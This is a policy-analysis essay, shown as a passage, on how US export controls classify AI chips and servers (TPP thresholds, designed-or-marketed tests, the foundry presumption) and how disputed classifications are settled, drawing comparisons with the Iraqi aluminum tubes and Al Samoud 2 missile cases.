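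Developers train large models on many chips at once, so a slower connection is a drawback, but each A800 could do as much arithmetic as an A100. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that some unlisted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped connection speed from the entry's criteria and added performance density. *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, from the law firm Fenwick, calls this an overhaul of the criteria. The A800's total processing performance (TPP) was then enough by itself to put the chip on the list.

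A chip now matches the entry if it meets any row of this table.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

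Two rules in 2026 added new numbers without changing these. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse applications to export some listed chips to China. They now decide case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) is below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The bureau named two qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By the makers' figures, their TPPs are about 15,800 and 20,900, so both are still listed and need a license.

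The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It applies TPP to whole data centers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000. An exporter needs a license for listed chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies more computing than this to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold:

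12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The rule also requires licenses for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes no new limits for individual chips.

### Products just under a limit

The next table applies the limits to Nvidia's published figures.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Listed under the current limits? |
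|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | No |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | No |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Yes |

The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it is fast enough to be listed. For China, Nvidia made the 4090D, which has about 11 percent fewer active cores and a TPP 2 percent below the limit of 4,800. The 4090D's density would put it in part a.2 if Nvidia sold it for data centers.

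The H20 is a data-center chip, so Nvidia had to keep it outside all four rows. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 in part b.1, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 in part b.2. It escapes b.2 only because its die is so large. With the same performance on less than 740 mm² of silicon, it would have been listed:

2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740

Nvidia did much the same with its next generation of gaming cards. The RTX 5090D, also made for China, has a TPP of about 4,750.

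Three products are very unlikely to fall within 2 percent of a limit by coincidence. Customers pay for speed and the limits are public, so a company that wants to sell to China without a license has a strong incentive to design the fastest chip the rules allow.

Iraq's tubes exceeded the limit only because they had to fit a rocket designed without regard to any control list. The H20's position relative to the control limits shows that its designers knew the entry, but not what any customer will do with the chip.

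A government can still reasonably object to chips designed this way. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. In April 2025, according to a company filing, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly and did not change the numbers in 3A090.

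### Circuits that the maker has switched off

Nvidia makes the H20 from the same silicon design as its much faster H100, whose TPP is about 15,800. The H20 is slower because Nvidia has disabled or limited much of what the silicon could do. If the entry applied to the silicon instead of the product, the H20 would be at more than six times the limit of 2,400.

The entry's wording does not settle which of these counts. Its technical notes define the operation rate as the "maximum value theoretically possible", which could include circuits that are present but switched off. But in the next sentence, this maximum is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material, which means the chip as sold. Companies and officials have followed the second reading. Nvidia sold the H20 without a license for over a year, and the government had to send a special notice to stop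 it.

Rating a chip by all the circuits on its die would also cause problems, because makers disable circuits for ordinary reasons. Large dies often have small defects, and a maker can sell an imperfect die by disabling the faulty parts. Even the A100 has only 108 of its die's 128 main processing blocks switched on. Counting all 128 would raise its TPP to about 5,900, even though the disabled blocks may not work.

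A more sensible test is whether a buyer could switch the circuits back on. Makers can disable circuits permanently by blowing tiny fuses on the die, or limit them through firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Firmware limits are easier to undo. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards, then accidentally released software that removed the limit.

The aluminum entry handles the same problem with the words "capable of," which cover tubes that a buyer could harden later. A chip limited by a firmware lock is like a tube that hasn't been heat-treated, because the buyer can raise its performance after the sale. A chip limited by a blown fuse is more like a tube made of a weaker alloy that heat treatment can't bring up to the limit, unless someone finds a way around the fuse.

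The 2022 version of 3A090 similarly covered chips that could be programmed to reach a connection speed of 600 GB/s. When Nvidia announced the A800, it said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The rule's wording about programming was removed along with the connection speed test, and the current definition of TPP has nothing as explicit. A note like the one for aluminum could define TPP to include any performance a buyer could restore by changing software.

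Disabled circuits also lower a chip's performance density, because they add nothing to its TPP but their area still counts as die area. A maker can therefore reduce a chip's performance density by using a large die and disabling much of it.

### Number formats and sparsity

Chips handle numbers in several formats, and a maker could choose the one with the lowest score. The entry prevents this by using whichever format gives the highest TPP. This matters for the RTX 4090, which is twice as fast when it keeps its running totals in 16 bits as when it keeps them in 32. Its TPP is therefore counted at the faster rate, as 5,285 rather than about 2,640.

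Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, a feature called sparsity that can double their stated speed. It helps only if the developer has arranged the model's numbers in that pattern, so the entry bases TPP on the ordinary, or dense, rate. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations per second, which is the 8-bit rate with sparsity. An exporter who multiplied that by eight would get 10,568, twice the correct TPP.

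A headline figure can mislead in both respects at once. Nvidia gives 2,375 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090D, which is faster than the RTX 4090's figure although the 5090D's TPP is lower. The newer figure uses 4-bit numbers as well as sparsity:

2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

These rules are clear once an exporter knows them, but the correct result still depends on the small print of a data sheet.

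### Several dies in one package

Many recent AI chips consist of two or more dies joined in one package. The entry applies to an "integrated circuit", and TPP is the total for all the processing units on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) treat the package as one item for measuring die area. An exporter adds up the areas of the logic dies inside it, including stacked dies and any memory built into a logic die. Separate memory dies and dies with older, flat transistors do not count.

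Packaging can therefore change whether dies are listed. A hypothetical die with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 800 mm² has a density of about 2.9, so on its own it matches none of the four rows. Two of these dies in one package have a combined TPP of 4,600 and the same density, which puts the package in part b.1. If the maker mounted the two dies in separate packages on one circuit board, neither package would be listed. The board wouldn't be listed either, because the entry for boards and computers covers them only if at least one chip inside reaches the limits.

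The two dies would probably work better in one package because data could move between them faster, so there is some reason to treat the cases differently. But the classification depends on assembly, which another company may do. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a customer could order dies that looked harmless and have a different firm package them into a product that exceeds the limits.

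### What an inspector could check

Some properties of a chip are nearly as easy to check as a tube's diameter. An inspector could open the package, measure the dies, count the memory stacks and see under a microscope what kind of transistors the chip uses. Software can report how many processing units are active and how fast the clock is running, and those two figures are most of what the TPP calculation needs. For the RTX 4090D, each of the 456 specialized units does 256 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at 2.52 billion cycles per second:

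456 × 256 × 2.52 billion ≈ 294 trillion operations per second

294.2 × 16 ≈ 4,707

This calculation also shows how narrow the margin is. A 4090D would reach 4,800 if it ran at 2.57 billion cycles per second, and many owners of gaming cards run them faster than the advertised clock rate. The entry avoids arguments about overclocking by using the highest figure the maker claims, but its main measured criterion therefore depends partly on documents.

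A speed test can more easily prove that a chip is over a limit than under it. A chip that achieves a rate equivalent to a TPP of 4,900 is over the 4,800 limit. One that achieves 4,300 may still be over it, because the test software, like most software, may not have used the chip fully. A low result from a strength test on soft aluminum is inconclusive in the same way.

This complicates the tests that the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires before chips go to China under the case-by-case policy. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment and certify that TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and built-in memory are "at or below" the exporter's figures. The H200's TPP is about 25 percent below the ceiling of 21,000, so a rough test is probably good enough. The MI325X's TPP is only 0.4 percent below it, so a laboratory would have to calculate the chip's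 peak from its design and clock rate instead of relying on a speed test.

An inspector would normally need the maker's records to learn other facts, including which blocks have blown fuses, whether a firmware lock can be removed and who holds the keys to change it. Exporters may lack even basic figures, such as a chip's performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised exporters who did not know that figure to let officials ask the designer, and added that officials would probably already have it.

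Factories that make chips for other companies have a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that designers could misstate a chip's performance, that contracts could stop a factory from analyzing the design file, and that performance was hard to judge from the file. It therefore used properties that a factory can check more easily. Since January 2025, factories and packaging firms have had to presume that any logic chip made with roughly the last decade's manufacturing processes is a listed data-center chip. A trusted designer can overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip's TPP and density. The factory or an approved packaging firm can also overcome it by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

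A factory can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. The estimate may be well above the true count, so if the estimate is under the limit, the true count very likely is too. But transistor count is only a proxy for TPP, which is a proxy for usefulness in AI. An earlier warning level of 50 billion transistors set in 2023 proved too high because some chips with fewer transistors could still reach the limits in 3A090.

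The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways that designers in countries where listed chips need a license could overcome the presumption. Officials had also planned to stop accepting figures from many designers that had not applied for approved status by April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended that deadline to the end of December.

### Arguments over numerical limits

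Numerical limits let a company work out before shipping a chip whether it is listed, without guessing what the buyer intends. Companies had complained that even the 2022 version was too complex. One told the government that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that others would break the rules by accident or refuse lawful sales to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the first claim in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but simplified the calculation.

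Looser wording, such as "chips useful for training advanced AI", would be harder to design around. But it would cover many products, and companies would have to ask officials about each one. It would also invite long disputes over whether a chip is suitable for that use, like the dispute over the tubes.

The main objection to a numerical limit is that a chip can fall below it and still do much of what worries the government. TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip generating text from a large model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but about twice its memory bandwidth, so it can be the better chip for that work. Limiting only arithmetic also encourages chipmakers to improve other aspects of performance. The January 2026 policy partly addresses this by limiting memory bandwidth, but 3A090 itself still has no such limit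 for processors.

Performance limits also become outdated as chips improve. A leading data-center chip had a TPP of about 4,800 in 2020, and by 2022 a gaming card had exceeded that. Whether to raise the limit is a policy decision that measurement can't settle, since raising it lets more capable chips through and keeping it restricts more and more ordinary products.

On balance, performance thresholds are still the better first test, because the alternative is to argue about purpose every time someone ships a chip. They work best when officials combine several measures and revise them often. Even then, sellers will adapt to whatever limit is in force. Within days of the November rule, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators of several linked data centers to check whether officials would count them as one, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the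 rest.

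## Classifying AI chips and servers by what they were designed or sold for

Nvidia makes the L4, a data-center card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, from the same silicon design. The gaming card is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a performance density of 8.7 by Nvidia's figures, compared with about 1,940 and 6.6 for the L4. Both cards meet the thresholds in part a.2 of entry 3A090, but only the L4 is covered, because classification also depends on what a chip was designed or sold for.

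### The note on data centers

This design criterion is in a note to entry 3A090. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, the note excludes items that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November 2026 changes does not include any change to this note.

On the natural reading, a chip is exempt only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers. If a company designs a chip for games and then advertises it to cloud providers, the exemption no longer applies. A chip's classification can therefore change after its release even if the chip itself does not. By contrast, the nuclear suppliers' phrase "especially designed or prepared" concerns what someone did to the object, so advertising a rocket tube for use in centrifuges could not have made it a controlled rotor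 tube.

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are listed whatever their purpose, but purpose still affects whether they need a license. Two exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), let exporters ship some listed items without a license. NAC covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the exporter must notify BIS before shipping. ACA requires no notification and mainly covers less sensitive destinations.

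| Chip's measurements | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Listed, no exception | Listed, NAC or ACA possible |
| TPP below 4,800, within part a.2 | Listed, no exception | Not listed |
| Within part b.1 or b.2 | Listed, NAC or ACA possible | Not listed |

BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* tells exporters to send the item's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document showing whether it is for data centers or consumers. Each notification may name only one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. Gaming cards are usually sold through distributors and shops, so the exception is of little use for ordinary retail sales. This probably helps explain why Nvidia designed the slightly slower RTX 4090D for China instead of relying on NAC to sell the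 RTX 4090 there.

### Evidence of design

The note does not define "designed or marketed", so an official has to judge from the product and how the company sells it. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and how well each separates data-center products from gaming cards.

| Evidence | Typical data-center product | Typical gaming card | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Module for a server board, or a slim card | Thick card for a desktop slot | Very well for modules |
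| Cooling | No fan, relies on the server's | Two or three large fans | Well |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary graphics memory | Well if the memory is high-bandwidth, poorly if not |
| Links to other chips | Fast direct links | None | Moderately |
| Display sockets | None | Three or four | Moderately |
| Drivers and license terms | Data-center use allowed | Data-center use forbidden | Poorly |
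| Advertising | Cloud computing and AI | Games | Well if it mentions data centers, poorly if not |
| Customers | Cloud companies and server makers | Shops and PC makers | Moderately |

Most rows have exceptions. The L4 uses ordinary graphics memory and has no fast link to other chips. Nvidia's L40S, another data-center card, has four display outputs. AMD put high-bandwidth memory on several gaming cards between 2015 and 2019, and Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, could link directly to a second card.

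Cooling is good evidence of what a card was designed for. A card without a fan overheats in an ordinary desktop computer, so a company that leaves off the fan gives up most of the gaming market. License terms are weaker evidence because they cost almost nothing to write. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the license for its gaming drivers to forbid their use in data centers, with an exception for blockchain work. That is some evidence that Nvidia did not mean the cards for data centers. But Nvidia charges several times as much for its data-center cards, so it also had a commercial reason to keep customers from buying the cheaper ones. The ban also suggests that some customers were already using gaming cards in data centers.

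Several of these features come from a single decision. An engineer designing a card for a server will make it slim and leave off the fan and usually the display sockets. An analyst who counts these as three independent signs will be overconfident, just as people were when they counted the tubes' alloy and the listing that followed from it as separate evidence.

Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios use, often have as much memory as data-center cards and a single fan that blows hot air out of the back, a design that also suits servers. An official who compares such a card only with a gaming card and a data-center card could easily decide that it resembles the data-center card. The CIA's table for the IAEA had the same fault, since it compared Iraq's tubes with two centrifuges but not with the rocket.

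### One chip, three cards

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, released in 2025, comes in two workstation editions and a server edition. All three have the same chip and 96 gigabytes of memory. The server edition has no fan. Nvidia rates the standard workstation edition at about 4,000 trillion operations per second, using 4-bit numbers and sparsity, so its TPP is well over the limit:

4,000 ÷ 2 × 4 = 8,000

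All of the editions are therefore listed, but an exporter could seek to send a workstation edition to China under NAC and would need a license for the server edition. The criterion works fairly well here because Nvidia itself distinguishes the two kinds of card, in both the hardware and the product name. Both kinds may still end up in servers, though, because a buyer can install a workstation card in one.

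Buyers have been converting gaming cards for use in servers for years. In November 2023 the website Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese workshops were taking the chips and memory off RTX 4090 cards and mounting them on slimmer boards with server-style cooling. By 2025 sellers were openly offering converted cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

Large companies were also interested in cards of this family. In July 2025 Nvidia announced a version of its RTX PRO line for China and promoted it for simulating factories and warehouses. In September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands and had begun testing them with server suppliers. Orders of that size are much better evidence of how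 the cards would be used than Nvidia's marketing is. They are also some evidence of what the cards were designed for, because Nvidia was working with those suppliers and presumably knew what the customers wanted.

### Whether widespread use changes what a product was designed for

Cryptocurrency miners bought so many of Nvidia's gaming cards in 2017 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the company $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had added to its gaming sales. Nobody concluded that Nvidia had designed those cards for mining. In 2021, Nvidia did release cards designed for mining, which had no display sockets, and it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine.

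How customers use a finished product cannot change what its engineers designed it for. But that use can be evidence of the design purpose if the company expected it, and it can shape the next product. Once a company knows that half the buyers of a card put it in servers, it may choose the next card's memory and cooling with those buyers in mind. An official should therefore look at what the designers knew when they designed the product. The company's internal product plans would be the best evidence, as the minutes of Iraq's rocket committee were for the tubes.

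Modifying a product is different from using it. A workshop that moves a gaming chip onto a new server board has designed a new card, even though it did not design the chip. Iraq would have done something similar if it had cut a rocket tube down into a rotor.

A gaming card can run an AI model without modification, which limits the comparison with the tubes. Iraq would have had to shorten, thin and balance a tube before using it in a centrifuge, and the result would probably have worked badly. Usefulness for AI is still no better evidence of Nvidia's intent than usefulness in a centrifuge was of Iraq's. But a government gives up more by exempting gaming cards than by exempting rocket tubes, because a buyer with a forbidden purpose has much less work to do.

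The ceiling of 4,800 is a reasonable answer to this. Officials control any chip above it, whatever the chip is for, and accept the risk below it so that most gaming cards stay uncontrolled. The nuclear suppliers did something similar with their two entries for tubes.

Separate rules cover how chips are used, such as the November 2026 controls on data centers that supply computing to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, these controls apply even if someone later switches chips from a permitted use to a restricted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. The same chips in the same building may therefore need a license for one kind of work and not for another, even though their classification under 3A090 stays the same.

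### Servers and boards

The classification of a server or circuit board depends mainly on the chips inside it. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips listed in 3A090. A graphics card counts as an assembly, so its classification depends on its chip. Many servers also fall under older entries, for example because they encrypt data. Those entries have paragraphs ending in ".z" for products that contain listed chips, so the chip controls still apply to servers classified there.

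Exemptions pass from chip to server in the same way. Under another note to 3A090, a chip that is exempt because it is not for data centers does not bring a server under 4A090 or the .z paragraphs. This can produce odd results. A server with eight RTX 4090Ds has a higher combined TPP than one with two H200s:

8 × 4,707 = 37,656 and 2 × 15,832 = 31,664

Of the two servers, only the H200 server is listed, provided the 4090D counts as a gaming product. The H200s would be better for training large models because they have much more memory and faster links. But the 4090D server is clearly a data-center machine too, and its exemption depends on how its chips were designed and marketed.

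A server company that advertises such a machine might seem to be marketing its chips for data centers. The note leaves unclear whose marketing counts. If every reseller's advertisements counted, the same chip could fall under the list entry when sold by one reseller but not by another, and Nvidia might not know. Counting only the chip maker's own marketing would be more predictable, but would let the maker leave that advertising to its partners. A sensible compromise would be to also count marketing by partners whose servers the chip maker has tested, certified or helped to design.

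The license exception works differently from the exemption. BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, which sets out both exceptions, excludes from NAC any item that is designed or marketed for data centers and meets the limits in 3A090.a. Since a server is also an item, the natural reading is that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 can qualify for NAC, while a rack server with eight of the same cards cannot. Whether a server is listed therefore depends on the chip's purpose, but whether the exception is available depends on the purpose of the server itself.

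A chassis shipped without accelerators, the chips that do the AI work, falls outside 4A090 because it contains nothing listed in 3A090. This holds even if its power supply, cooling and sockets would suit no other use. The gap is limited because the accelerators need their own license wherever they are shipped. The chassis may also need a license under other rules, since US exporters may not knowingly supply even unlisted parts for a supercomputer in China without one.

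An order for empty chassis can still be useful evidence about end use. During the tubes dispute, the lack of orders for bearings and end caps counted against the centrifuge theory. A company that buys 500 chassis that hold eight accelerators each presumably expects to get 4,000 accelerators. That is a good reason to ask who will supply them, though the supplier may be Chinese.

Servers that mix listed and unlisted chips are simpler to classify, because one listed chip is enough to put the whole server on the list. A server with seven RTX 4090Ds and one L4 is listed because of the L4, even though the L4 is its slowest card. If the seller removes the L4, the server is no longer listed. Officials should classify the server as shipped and record the card in each slot, because a buyer can change the cards in minutes.

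### The foundry presumption

A chip factory knows less about a chip's purpose than an exporter of finished cards does, because it may never see the finished product and often has no advertising for it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip both meets the limits in 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. A chip counts as advanced if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.

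Without the presumption about purpose, a factory could concede that a chip might be fast but say it was for games, which would either take the chip off the list or make it eligible for NAC.

The rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption: figures from an approved or authorized designer, a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors from the factory, or such a count from a packaging firm. The factory's count qualified only if the factory packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A packaging firm had to be on an approved list.

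BIS initially approved 24 packaging firms and 33 designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Other designers could count as authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agreed to give information to the factory, which would pass it on to BIS.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports in 2029 and after. The text published in January 2025 left out 2028, surely by mistake, so on a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year.

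None of the three routes directly tests what the chip is for. BIS presumes a purpose and lets companies rebut it mainly with numbers, which are easier to check but are imperfect substitutes. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip with 19 billion transistors, passes easily. The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti share a die that has 35.8 billion transistors and needs no high-bandwidth memory, so from 2029 a factory could clear it by transistor count, although the L4 is a listed data-center product. The RTX 4090's die has 76 billion transistors, so a factory could clear a gaming chip of that size only through its designer.

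The presumption applies only to factories and packaging firms. It does not cover finished products under 4A090 or the .z paragraphs, so in practice it mostly affects factories sending chips to a designer or packager. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and compliance was required from 31 January. According to a correction in the Federal Register (2025), chips under the presumption needed a license for any destination, while other chips in 3A090.a needed one only for particular groups of countries.

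BIS has since changed the rule twice. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave authorized designers until the end of 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can keep authorized status for only 180 days. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

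The second change, in November 2026, was stricter. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the factory and packager routes are now closed to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They are also closed to designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell firms in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit.

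### A stated presumption and an unstated one

Many US analysts expected Iraq to restart its nuclear program, and that expectation also worked as a presumption. Because nobody wrote it down as a rule, nobody had to say what evidence would overcome it. A real rocket with the same dimensions as the tubes ought to have been enough, but the CIA treated it as a probable cover story.

The foundry rule is better in this respect because a company can read in advance what it must show and who may show it. A factory that packages an eligible chip and counts 12 billion transistors has met the test. An official who is still suspicious cannot raise the standard for that shipment without changing the rule or finding another ground.

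The presumption only determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does; it is not a finding about the chip. A factory that presumes a phone chip to be a data-center chip does not believe it is one, and neither does BIS, which provided the three routes because it expected the rule to catch a "substantial number of low-risk transactions". In the tubes case, by contrast, officials went from presuming a nuclear purpose to asserting one, and then cited it as a reason for war.

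The foundry rule requires factories to complete a form about each authorized designer, and one warning sign on the form is that a party seems to be paying too much. The majority in the NIE made the same argument about Iraq's $17.50 tubes, and it was wrong about the price. An unexplained "yes" on the form obliges the factory to investigate before it goes ahead, which is a reasonable use of such weak evidence.

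### Objections to the presumption

The rule burdens many companies that have nothing to do with AI. Large designers can get approval and then supply data sheets, but small ones may lack the staff or the record of past exports that BIS considers. 이 reports that small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the routes that BIS has now narrowed. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean, and they may lose business as a result.

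BIS answered in 2025 that the vast majority of the factories' revenue came from countries whose designers could be authorized. It also placed the reporting duty on the few factories able to make such chips instead of on their many customers. This was a fair reply while a small designer in Malaysia could still rely on a factory's transistor count, but it is weaker now that such a designer needs approval or a license even for a chip that everyone agrees is too small for serious AI work.

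Another objection is that the rule makes companies prove a negative. No designer can show that nobody will ever use its chip in a data center. Iraq faced a similar demand when the CIA faulted its 2002 declaration for failing to explain the tubes, although an explanation would probably not have satisfied the agency. The foundry rule mostly avoids this problem because it requires positive facts, such as a transistor count or a TPP, from the companies most likely to have them. A burden of proof is easier to justify when the party that bears it can meet it by producing its own records.

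Designers with Chinese parent companies can no longer use this defense. They have never been eligible for approved or authorized status, and the November 2026 rule barred them from the other two routes. The factories that make their chips must treat an advanced logic chip as a listed data-center chip no matter how few transistors it has, and apply for a license where one is required. The government may have good reasons for this, since shell companies have lied about chips before. But the classification then depends on who owns the designer, so a later investigator can't use it to determine what the chip can do or what it was for.

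## Procedures for settling a disputed classification

BIS alone decides how to classify a chip, and an exporter who disagrees has to argue with the office that wrote the rule. When two governments disagree about an entry in a shared list, neither can decide for the other. There was no agreed way to settle the dispute over the tubes. The US agencies counted votes in an NIE, the IAEA ran its own inquiry, and neither side had to accept the other's answer. Governments have handled some comparable disputes better, with methods that suit different kinds of disagreement.

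### A technical panel on the Al Samoud 2

While the IAEA was investigating the tubes, other UN inspectors had to decide whether an Iraqi missile exceeded a numerical limit. Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. These inspectors worked for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced the Special Commission as the inspecting body for missiles and chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC was most concerned about the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fueled missile built around the engine of the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile.

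Most of the evidence came from Iraq's own declarations. In a working document dated 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC (2003) counted 23 flight tests, of which 13 went farther than 150 km and the longest reached 183 km. Iraq said it was still developing the missile, although it had already delivered about 63 to its armed forces. Hans Blix (2003), the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January in *An Update on Inspection* that Iraqi officials had promised a final range below the limit. He considered the long flights significant but wanted more technical work before reaching a conclusion, and he asked Iraq to stop the flight tests in the meantime.

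Experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States met in New York on 10 and 11 February. A Russian expert was nominated but could not attend, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The panel had Iraq's data and four computer simulations run separately by experts from four countries. It concluded unanimously that both declared versions of the missile could fly more than 150 km, and Blix (2003) informed the Iraqi government of this in *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*.

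All four simulations used figures that Iraq had declared, so they were not fully independent. But Iraq had a strong incentive to understate the missile's range, so false figures would more probably have hidden a violation than created one. The shared data therefore did little to weaken the finding.

Iraq objected that its test missiles had flown without warheads or guidance systems, which made them much lighter than operational missiles. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Pledges to Destroy Missiles, Inspectors Finalize Report* (2003) quotes a letter in which Amer al-Saadi, Saddam Hussein's scientific adviser, called the decision "unjust" and its timing political. A lighter missile does fly farther, but UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains that the UN monitoring plan covered any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 km "regardless of payload". An army can fit a lighter warhead later,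 just as a buyer can harden soft aluminum after delivery.

On 21 February, 76 days after Iraq declared the missiles, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy them. Saadi accepted the order in principle, and destruction began on 1 March. By 17 March, Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a daily update from the IAEA (2003). In June, however, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) put the total at 50 of the 75 missiles Iraq had declared as deployed. The larger number may include missiles that had not left the factory. About 98 percent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

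The panel also looked at the Al Fatah, a solid-fuel missile that had flown 161 km in a test. Iraq gave its range as 144 km. The experts said they could not judge the missile until Iraq clarified its data, and the war started before UNMOVIC could get the clarification. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) does not settle the question. Because the experts were willing to leave this missile undecided, their unanimous finding on the other is more convincing.

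Range was hard to regulate because it depends on the payload, the fuel load and how long the engine burns, all of which engineers can change late in development. The Special Commission had therefore set extra limits that were easier to check. In 1994 it told Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fueled missiles below 600 mm, and in 1997 it prohibited the use of SA-2 engines in ballistic missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but while inspectors were in the country it did not produce missiles that broke them. The Al Samoud 2, developed after the inspectors left, was 760 mm in diameter.

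### A tribunal on monitors, set-top boxes and printers

Unlike the missile experts, who knew what the limit meant and had to work out what the missile could do, the governments in the trade dispute EC – IT Products disagreed about the meaning of the list. They largely knew what the products could do.

In the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, governments promised to charge no import duties on a list of technology products. The European Union (EU) later charged duties of up to 14 percent on some flat-panel displays, set-top boxes, and printers that could also scan, fax or copy. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012), the EU argued that a computer screen that could show videos was more like a television, and that new multifunction products should not be covered until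 the parties had reviewed the list. The complainants replied that this reading would soon make the agreement obsolete.

The panel's findings appeared in August 2010 as the WTO's *European Communities and Its Member States*. The panel started from the ordinary meaning of the words in the EU's tariff commitments. A government can limit a commitment by specifying dimensions or technical features, but if it used general words, a panel should not add limits afterward. The EU had promised duty-free treatment for flat-panel displays in general terms, so it did not matter that some of the disputed displays had DVI, a digital video connection developed after 1996. The panel also observed that the negotiators had known about monitors that could accept signals from several sources. It thought that even if the disputed monitors were new, this was of "limited relevance".

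The EU had promised duty-free treatment to set-top boxes "which have a communication function". It argued that this wording excluded boxes that could also record programs. The panel answered that "have" did not mean "have only". The description also mentioned a modem, which the EU took to mean a telephone modem of the kind common in 1996. The panel defined a modem by its function, connecting to the internet, so Ethernet and wireless equipment also counted. But it accepted that a product could gain so many other functions that it was no longer a set-top box. Officials would have to decide this case by case, based on the product's objective characteristics when it arrived at the border.

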